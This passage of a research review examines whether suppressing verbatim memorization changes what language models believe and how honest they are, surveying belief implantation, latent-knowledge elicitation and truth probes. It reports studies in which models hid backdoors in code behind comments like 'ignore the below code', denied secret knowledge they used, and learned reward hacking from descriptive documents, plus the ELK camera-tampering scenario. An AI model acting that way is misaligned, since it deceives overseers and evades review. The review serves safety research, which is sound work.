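Perplexity and similar scores are weak evidence about whether a model retains rare facts. Only Merullo and colleagues asked closed-book questions, and they found losses of rare facts. The pruned GPT-2 XL might show losses on the same questions too.

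Model size explains less of the difference between these results. Eichin and colleagues could stop recitation by intervening on a single attention head in small Pythia models, while Huang and colleagues found the memorized information spread over many components in a Pythia model of similar or smaller size. Both findings can be true if many components contribute to recitation and one of them is necessary. A very large model might have enough capacity to store wording and facts more separately, but none of these experiments edited a model with more than 7 billion parameters.

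The choice of what to remove probably matters more. The curvature edit removes anything that few texts use, which by definition includes rare facts. BalancedSubnet targets particular passages, and the edited model kept nearly all of its trivia knowledge but less of its knowledge of simple relations. The same distinction may apply during training, where differential privacy resembles the curvature edit more closely than the goldfish loss does.

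## Experiments on what models believe from text they are not trained to repeat

A model might treat a claim as true without being able to recite any text that states it. Researchers study such beliefs mainly by implanting false claims, which a model is unlikely to believe already. In these experiments, models came to act on claims that appeared in their training data in thousands of different wordings, and sometimes worked out facts that no training document stated. Almost none of this work involved methods of suppressing recitation, so most of its implications for those methods are inferences.

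### Implanting a claim through many documents

The usual technique is synthetic document fine-tuning. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, start with a detailed description of a world in which a false claim is true. A language model splits this description into key facts, lists types of document that might mention each one, and writes and revises tens of thousands of documents. The model under test then trains on these documents as if they were more pretraining text.

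In their main experiments, Wang, Griffin and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on 40,000 documents. In one set, the documents advised baking cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F and using frozen butter. The loss included the documents' text, so the experiments didn't test token dropping. But the documents all differed and the model usually trained on each one only once, so it probably couldn't reproduce many of them verbatim. They don't report an extraction test that would confirm this.

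The experiments measured belief with multiple-choice and open-ended questions. In the most demanding test, the model saw both the true and the false description and had to reason about which was right. The models accepted all but the most implausible claims, and their scores on the most demanding test fell as the claims became less plausible. Translating the questions into other languages made little difference, which suggests that the beliefs didn't depend on the English wording of the documents.

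A model may also act on a claim that it rejects on reflection. After training on documents about an inverse cube law of gravity, Haiku used that law to solve a physics problem, but it recognized the inverse square law as correct when shown both. In another experiment, a system prompt told the model to hide backdoors in code, and the training documents claimed that human reviewers skip code below a comment such as "ignore the below code". The model sometimes added such comments, although it nearly always identified the claim as false in the most demanding test. Putting the claim in the system prompt had the same effect, so this behaviour is weak evidence of a stored belief.

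### How deep the beliefs go

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B. They sorted the claims by plausibility into events after the model's training cutoff, events before it, subtle technical errors and blatant falsehoods. They compared three ways of implanting the claims: training on synthetic documents, a persuasive system prompt, and AlphaEdit, which edits facts directly in the weights.

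The tests of generality used tasks in which the claim mattered only indirectly. A model that believed the claim about a higher baking temperature should use that temperature in code for a smart oven and allow for it when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Models given the system prompt or trained on the synthetic documents usually did so, except when the claim was blatantly false, but models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not.

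To challenge the models' beliefs, Slocum and colleagues told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. In another test, a second model argued against the claim for four turns. Beliefs from synthetic documents mostly survived, apart from some blatant falsehoods, but models with the system prompt often abandoned the claim. Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, believed six implanted claims about as firmly after 1,200 tokens of reasoning as after very few.

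Probes are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, and they were used to test how the models represented the implanted claims internally. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements usually classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. They did the same for claims given only in the system prompt, which the models often abandoned under pressure, so passing this test doesn't show that a belief is robust.

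Slocum and colleagues ran a stricter test, searching for any direction in the activations that separates implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 claims they had not implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 claims and tested it on the remaining one. The probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all the false events dated after the cutoff and three of the five dated before it. Detecting a falsehood this way doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it, because the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the probes may have picked up on that.

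Part of the apparent success on the most plausible claims was there before training. The researchers had chosen surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime, so even the untrained model often favoured the false version in which the event didn't happen.

*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* partly replicates the work of Wang, Griffin and colleagues and argues that measurement is the main problem. On this view, models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that a single test could check.

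### Stating a claim and using it

Other experiments show how far those tendencies can diverge. *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby et al., 2026) taught Qwen3 models invented facts, for example that a certain metal melts when it gets cold. Some models trained repeatedly on one statement of each fact in two formats. Others trained on 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and consequences.

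After repeated training, a model could often state a fact but not use it. The share of answers that contained the fact was 26 to 28 percentage points higher than the share that answered the question correctly. After training on varied examples, the gap was 3 to 4 points. After learning twenty facts in sequence, a model correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier ones with repeated training and 46% with varied training.

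In 54 cases after repeated training, the model failed every question about an earlier fact, but the log-probability of a sentence stating that fact still retained a median of 69% of its increase from training. A model can therefore keep a trace of a sentence while losing the ability to use its content, which is the reverse of believing a claim without being able to recite it.

A model can also give a false answer without acting on it much. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false documents about capital cities. When asked directly, the models chose the false answer 95.8% to 100% of the time. In a card game that depended on the same facts, they made false choices only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on matching truthful documents.

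*Layer of Truth* (2025) reports that continued pretraining on plausible falsehoods can overwrite a model's internal representation of facts. It defines belief as a learned preference between competing versions of a fact. By that definition, the models in the capital-city experiment believed nearly everything they had read. They believed much less of it by a definition that also requires a model to use a claim.

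### Facts that no training document states

All these models were trained on documents that stated the claim somewhere. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) left the claim out of the training data. They gave five well-known cities code names, such as "City 50337" for Paris, and trained GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between these and other cities. In one example, the question was how far City 50337 is from Sydney, and the answer was 16,900 km. No example compared a coded city with a place less than 2,000 km away, and none stated which city a code name stood for.

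When asked which city a code name stood for, the trained models answered correctly 56% of the time on average. They also gave the correct local food an average probability of 57% when the other options came from neighbouring countries. They did both without writing out any reasoning or seeing the training examples again.

The method also worked for abstract facts, though less consistently. Models trained on the inputs and outputs of simple functions could often write down the function, and models trained on individual coin flips learned the coin's bias. Distinguishing a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time takes at least 122 flips at 90% confidence, so a small set of memorized examples would not have been enough. GPT-3.5 did worse when it was given up to 200 of the examples in its prompt instead of being trained on them. This suggests that the models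 inferred the hidden facts during training and didn't just recall examples when asked.

The experiment also used a form of masking, since only the answers counted in the loss. The models therefore read "City 50337" thousands of times but were never trained to produce it. In the function task, they still did better than the baseline at giving a function's code name from its description. This is some evidence that a model can learn to produce a token it has only read.

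A goldfish mask would probably not stop such inferences, because no single token states the fact. Each coded city appeared in about 5,000 examples. If each answer were one token, a mask with k = 4 would leave roughly 3,800 of them in the loss. Three exact distances are enough to fix a point on a globe. The training distances were somewhat noisy, so the model needed more than three, but still far fewer than the mask would leave. Blocking the inference would require masking nearly all the evidence, as Rathi and Radford did for medicine.

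Treutlein and colleagues called the ability unreliable and doubted that models of the time could use it for complex, safety-relevant inferences. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they compared, and both models are now several generations old. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) studies the related ability of models to use facts from earlier training to make inferences about later training data.

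Other follow-up papers show that training on documents can change a model's behaviour even when the documents only describe that behaviour. In preliminary work, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues) trained models on documents discussing whether Claude tends to exploit flaws in how its work is scored. The documents contained no demonstrations, but training on them could make models exploit such flaws more or less often. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trained models on documents about the principles they were meant to follow, then gave them alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on earlier.

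### Learning from masked text

The most direct evidence that a model can learn from text without being trained to produce it comes from SLUNG ("selective loss to understand but not generate"), the method Wang and colleagues used to teach models about invented people without teaching them the names. In their larger experiment, on toxic language, they took OLMo 1B near the end of pretraining and replaced about 5% of its last 4 billion tokens with Reddit discussions that the original developers' filter would have rejected. They trained one version with the loss masked on toxic sentences, another with unlikelihood training on the most toxic of those sentences, and a third with the ordinary loss on everything.

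The researchers then trained probes on the models' activations to tell toxic comments from harmless ones. The probes did better on both SLUNG models than on the model trained with the ordinary loss, which also wrote far more toxic text. Training only on the harmless Reddit sentences didn't improve recognition, so the gain came from reading the toxic ones. But recognizing an insult is different from believing a claim, and a probe measures what information the activations contain, not what the model would assert.

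The experiment with invented people, who were all authors, comes closer to factual knowledge. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 1B on answers to questions about them and then asked the questions:

| | Answer included an author's name | Fully correct | Some correct information |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Ordinary loss | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| Names masked | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
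| Names penalized | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

The model without fine-tuning mostly copied names from the questions. Masking the names removed about 30% of the gain in fully correct answers, even though the facts themselves stayed in the loss. The models also still recited the text around the names, so the experiment doesn't separate learning the facts from memorizing their wording. In one published example, the model with penalized names reproduced fourteen consecutive words of a training answer about an author's reviews.

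Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train a model to believe any new claim in its prompt. They placed a false claim before each training document and trained Qwen3-8B on the document, leaving the claim out of the loss. On simple questions about claims not used in training, the model acted on the claim without citing the prompt 9% of the time before training and 86% of the time after training on 10,000 other claims. These beliefs were weaker under pressure than those from ordinary synthetic document fine-tuning.

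The prompt contained the claim at test time, so the result doesn't show that the model had stored a masked statement in its weights. Many of the documents also restated the claim in text that did count toward the loss. At the learning rate Sutradhar and Roger chose, training raised belief only when the prompt contained the claim. At two higher rates, training also raised belief when the prompt omitted it.

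The difference is probably because a model that has just read a claim can predict much of the following document without storing the claim. If so, a model trained with a goldfish mask may learn less from repeated mentions within a document than one would expect from their number. If the mask leaves the first "Szeged" in a biography of Ilse Varga out of the loss, the model can still predict later ones by copying it, so training on them does less to link the town to her name. No experiment seems to have tested this.

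Sutradhar and Roger also found that implanting claims one at a time with synthetic documents made models worse at telling real things from invented ones that were not in their training data. Their own method largely avoided this.

### Predictions for methods that suppress recitation

No study published by December 2026 seems to have tested what models believe after training with the goldfish loss. The same may be true of private training and recall penalties, but this is less certain. Existing studies still support some predictions.

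A goldfish mask rarely drops the same answer from every wording of a claim, so it should do little to stop a model from believing a claim implanted through thousands of varied documents. For the same reason, it would do little against a propaganda campaign that rewrites its message for every website.

Suppressing memorization is more likely to remove a false claim that has only one wording, but the false impression may remain even if the model loses the claim's key detail. Tian and Rizoiu also trained models on misleading Facebook posts about arson arrests during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The models still said that people had been arrested for arson even when they lost the inflated number of arrests. A mask that dropped only the number might have the same effect.

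Differential privacy should keep a model from reliably believing a claim that appears in only one training sequence, just as it prevents reliable recall of that sequence. It gives no useful guarantee when the claim is spread over 40,000 documents, although VaultGemma's poor trivia scores suggest that the model might still believe the claim less strongly than it would after ordinary training.

The prediction for recall penalties depends on which tokens they target. The SLUNG results suggest that a model can still learn the facts around a penalized name, but they don't show what a model believes about a claim when the penalty targets the words that state it.

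## Whether suppression would help or hinder honesty and the elicitation of latent knowledge

A model may believe one thing and assert another. Honesty means asserting what one believes, so a model that sincerely repeats an implanted falsehood is honest but inaccurate. No published experiment seems to have measured how the goldfish loss or a penalty on exact recall affects honesty, and the arguments on both sides rely on models trained in other ways. Those arguments give little reason to expect suppression to help much. The case that it would do harm is stronger for recall penalties than for token-dropping methods like the goldfish loss.

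### How a model can be dishonest

The operational definition of belief counts assertion as part of believing. By that definition, a model that uses a fact in its reasoning but denies it when asked doesn't believe the fact, yet this is the clearest case of dishonesty. To detect such cases, researchers need evidence of what a model knows that doesn't depend on its answer to the direct question.

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) trained models to use secret knowledge while denying that they had it. One model gave replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing that the user was female. The most effective way to expose the secrets was to write the beginning of a reply and let the model continue it. An earlier paper, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), trained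 a model to hint at a secret word that appeared nowhere in its training data or prompt. Both prompting the model and analysing its activations recovered the word. An extraction test could not have found it, because no training passage contained it.

### Two reporters with the same loss

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers a harder problem, in which people can't check the answers. Its example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI's predictor forecasts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the AI chooses the sequence whose forecast people like best. Some actions would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the forecast would look just as good. To forecast the picture correctly after tampering, the predictor must have inferred that the camera would no longer show the real room, but the picture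 doesn't reveal this.

The developers could add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They would have to train it on situations simple enough for people to know the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well in this training. The direct translator converts what the predictor has computed into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, and people can't label those situations reliably. If some training labels contain human mistakes, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces them. ARC, the research group that published the report, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and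 a human's.

Token dropping doesn't favour either reporter. If both give the same probability to every token of every training answer, they have the same loss on any subset of those tokens. If some labels are wrong, a mask that ignores content leaves about the same share of wrong labels in the loss. The human simulator also doesn't need to remember particular sentences, since it imitates a way of judging that appears throughout the data. Suppression could only have an indirect effect, by changing what the model stores and how easily the model or an auditor can retrieve it.

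### Common falsehoods and TruthfulQA

Models learn popular misconceptions by imitating people, so a model that copies less might repeat fewer of them. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the 817 questions in *TruthfulQA* to test for such errors, which they call imitative falsehoods. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person. Larger models generally did worse. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered only that you smash a mirror, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

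Lin and colleagues also found evidence against this argument. When they reworded the questions, the models' truthfulness scores did not change substantially, so the falsehoods didn't depend on the exact wording of the question. A goldfish mask would also do little to keep models from learning misconceptions that appear in so many wordings. In Zhang and Emami's experiments, TruthfulQA scores rose with stronger pressure to memorize, which if anything suggests that suppression would make models less truthful.

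A higher TruthfulQA score wouldn't necessarily mean more honesty either. The benchmark counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "I don't know" and irrelevant truths both qualify. If suppression made a model lose facts and answer vaguely as a result, its score could rise.

Larger models no longer tend to give more false answers. *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, a January 2025 post, reports that the highest-scoring models are now often the most capable ones. Scores seem to improve with size even in base models, but chat models still do substantially better than base models of similar general ability. The post attributes this difference to training after pretraining, which probably affects these misconceptions far more than a goldfish mask would.

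The post also introduced a new multiple-choice version, because Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025), had shown in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the old version without seeing the questions. The new version offers one right and one wrong answer, but Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) found in *Judging by the Cover* that it still gives clues. A classifier correctly labeled 68.9% of the answers without seeing the questions, using six surface features such as an answer's length and its number of negations. The number of negations was the most useful feature, since the right answer to a question about a myth is often a denial.

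Namjoo and colleagues released 476 of the 790 question pairs as a subset on which these features barely help. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that some of TruthfulQA's reference answers are wrong or outdated. A gain of a few points after suppression would therefore be weak evidence of greater truthfulness, since it could reflect a greater tendency to choose negative sentences.

### Familiar phrasing

If a model can't rely on remembered sentences, its answers might depend less on how a question is worded. This would make honesty easier to assess, because it is hard to say what a model believes if its answer changes with the wording. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found some dependence on wording in six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. When 100 MMLU questions were rewritten to refer to things indirectly, average accuracy fell by 7.0 percentage points, and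 by 19.8 points in both law and ethics. But an indirect question can be harder in itself, and the 100 questions covered six subjects, so the figures for law and ethics rest on few questions.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, by contrast, rewording the questions made no significant difference. The two results are compatible if models were trained on the MMLU questions themselves but learned Wikipedia's facts in many forms. Suppression could then make benchmark scores more trustworthy by keeping models from memorizing the test. There is less reason to expect it to make the underlying knowledge more flexible, because a goldfish model still learns to predict each supervised answer from the exact words before it.

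### Truth probes

Probes would be a poor check on honesty if they worked only on familiar text. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested this on ten models with up to 70 billion parameters. They altered true and false statements by adding typos, translating them, or rearranging them into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*. They trained new probes on the altered statements, so a lower score meant the activations themselves separated truth from falsehood less well. On simple statements in their original form, probes of Llama 3.1 8B scored at least 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores fell as statements became less predictable to the model, and on MMLU they fell even for questions the model answered correctly.

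The experiment didn't vary memorization, so it doesn't show whether weaker memorization would produce more robust representations of truth. Haller and colleagues measured unfamiliarity by perplexity, and a typo raises perplexity whether or not the model has memorized the original sentence. They also found that representations were not most robust for the topics with the most training text. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports more encouraging results for capable models, in which probes trained on simple statements also worked on logical variations and on question answering.

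Suppression could even weaken truth probes, according to one account of how truth representations arise. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that false claims cluster. In a collection of news articles, two claims from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. A model that detects the first false claim can therefore predict the rest of the text better.

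In one experiment, a tiny model was trained on pairs of facts that were either both correct or both random. It first memorized the facts and only later began to separate true from false, by comparing the answer it had memorized with the answer in the text. When the two answers matched, they largely cancelled out in its activations, and the model became more confident about the next fact.

If large models work this way, a model has to store the true answer before it can recognize a false one. A mask that kept a model from learning Ilse Varga's birthplace would then also keep a probe from telling whether she was born in Szeged or Vienna. "True" in this toy world means what the training data usually states, so such a probe might accept a widespread misconception, as the human simulator would. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) similarly argues that internal states mainly reflect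 the recall of knowledge rather than truthfulness.

Probes may also follow the model's answer instead of its knowledge. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes a probe trained on a model's first answers in a conversation and then left unchanged. After the user replied, the probe's output in Qwen2.5-7B moved with whichever answer the model kept. Such a probe would not detect when a model's answer differs from what it knows.

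### Knowledge that a model can't express

The first argument for harm is that suppression could widen the gap between what a model knows and what it can say. Ordinary models already have such a gap, according to Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. They measure knowledge of a fact by how well a scoring method ranks the possible answers:

K = (correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all correct–incorrect pairs)

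Expressed knowledge is measured by scores based on the model's output probabilities, such as the probability it gives to an answer, or to the word "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. Internal knowledge is measured by a linear probe on the model's activations. If the probe ranks answers better than every output-based score, the model has hidden knowledge.

Gekhman and colleagues asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions each and sampled 1,000 answers per question. One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76, but the probe ranked both correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", above all four wrong ones. Measured internal knowledge exceeded expressed knowledge by 40% on average, 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked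 the right answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

Nobody had trained these models to hide anything. Token dropping might add to the gap, because a model can learn what follows from "Szeged" without being trained to predict "Szeged". It might then recognize Varga's birthplace in a list but be unable to name it. Similarly, the models in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* had more trouble producing answers to reversed questions than to questions in the original direction, but they could pick the right answer from a list about as well for the reversed questions, and often better.

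Papers disagree about how much models know beyond what they say. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) describes internal signals of correctness that models' answers don't use, but the paper also appears under the title *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* suggests that the right prompt may bring out knowledge that appears hidden. *MechELK* (2026) reports identifying latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where a model's answer was wrong or evasive, a rate that would be surprising if many wrong answers came from ignorance.

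Even a large gap of this kind wouldn't be dishonesty, because a model that can't retrieve Szeged isn't choosing to conceal it. Its answers would still mislead an auditor who relied on them, just as deliberate concealment would.

### Training a model away from what it knows

Token dropping may leave a model unable to report what was in its training data, but it never rewards the model for withholding that information. A penalty on exact recall can reward withholding directly. Suppose a model has learned from several articles that Varga was born in Szeged, and developers then penalize it for reciting one of them. The penalty shrinks if the model gives "Szeged" a lower probability where that article names the town. The model could achieve this by forgetting the birthplace, or by keeping the information and writing something else. Training on the other articles favours keeping it, because it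 still helps to predict their text. The result would be latent knowledge that training had rewarded the model for not reporting.

This is an argument about incentives, and no experiment on recall penalties seems to have tested it. The closest evidence comes from unlearning, where developers try to remove knowledge from a finished model. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) applied three unlearning methods, including a form of gradient ascent and training on wrong answers. They then retrained the model on some of the facts and tested it on others that couldn't be inferred from them. For facts from pretraining, accuracy returned to at least 88% of what the original model achieved after the same retraining. Guessing accounts for part of that figure because the tests were multiple choice, but most of the information evidently survived.

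By Deeb and Roger's strict standard, a fact is gone only if a different answer would not have led to predictably different weights. Token dropping doesn't guarantee this either, since the dropped token still affects what the model learns about later tokens. But unlike an unlearned model, a goldfish model was never trained to produce the answer at that point and then trained to avoid it.

Knowledge can also survive training to answer falsely. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. In one task, the models judged whether sums were correct, and when the prompt contained Bob, they were trained to accept sums whose first digit was one too high.

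Mallen and colleagues trained probes only in Alice's contexts and tested them in Bob's. The best method scored 89% on a scale where 0% means following Bob's errors and 100% means tracking the truth as well as in Alice's contexts. It scored 75% when trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones, which is the situation that matters most for eliciting latent knowledge.

These models still had to give Alice true answers, so training favored keeping the truth available. A penalty on every mention of a fact would provide no such incentive, and the fact might disappear from the model. The results are also least informative about atomic facts, because on questions about capitals and authors the truthful and untruthful baselines were too close together to give a meaningful percentage.

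A recall penalty may not make a model less honest. It applies to the continuation of a particular text, so the model may learn only to vary its wording there and still answer questions correctly. In the SLUNG experiment with invented authors, penalizing the names preserved about as much correct information as masking them did. Declining to recite a chapter also isn't dishonest if the model says it is declining. The risk is greater when the penalty targets a fact, such as Varga's birthplace, and nothing trains the model to admit that it is leaving the fact out, because the model may then name another town.

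### Audits without recitation

When a model recites a document, outsiders get evidence that the document was in its training data. If a model can complete a patient's private medical letter, the patient has good reason to think it was trained on the letter, and a regulator could check for propaganda in the same way. Suppression removes much of this evidence, although a model can still believe claims from texts it can't recite. Membership inference still detected most of the repeated passages in goldfish models, but it requires the model's probabilities and a copy of the suspected text.

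Some measures of knowledge also depend on recitation. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* tests whether a model has stored a fact by prompting it with the original passage. When a goldfish model was trained on that passage, the mask may have left the answer out of the loss, so the test could underestimate what the model has learned from other sources.

A lack of exact copies can also give false reassurance. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a filter that, during generation, blocks any token that would complete a string from a list of training text, so the model picks another. Models with this filter often produced near-copies, with changed spacing, misspellings or "&" in place of "and".

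They also tested the filter in Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant. It blocked a famous piece of code from the game *Quake*, but Copilot reproduced the code when the prompt used French variable names. In models without a filter, they found up to twice as much memorized text when they counted close copies as well as exact ones.

This warning applies most strongly to filters, which leave the weights unchanged. *K-Bench* (2026) makes a similar point about unlearning methods that intervene only while a model is running. The goldfish loss, by contrast, changes what the model learns, and its low ROUGE-L scores show that it suppresses close copies as well as exact ones. But an auditor who tested a model trained this way only for recitation would learn little about which facts or beliefs it had taken from a document.

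### Quotations and guesses

Readers can search for an exact quotation to find its source, but a goldfish model is more likely to misquote. For a 50-token passage that exists in only one version, a mask with k = 50 drops at least one token 64% of the time, and a mask with k = 4 almost always does. The model may still guess the missing words correctly. If it guesses wrong and presents the result as a quotation, it misstates what the source says. Famous passages are safer because they appear in slightly different copies, and tokens dropped from one copy may be kept in another. The main harm is that sources become harder to trace, since even an exact quotation isn't evidence that its content is true.

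If suppression keeps a model from learning an atomic fact, such as where Varga was born, the model has no belief to report, and honesty requires it to express uncertainty. That may be harder for a goldfish model, because its familiarity with the rest of her biography would be a poor guide to whether it has learned the town, though nobody seems to have tested this.

Reasoning before answering is unlikely to recover most of the facts that a model has not stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, it recovered at most about a fifth of them.
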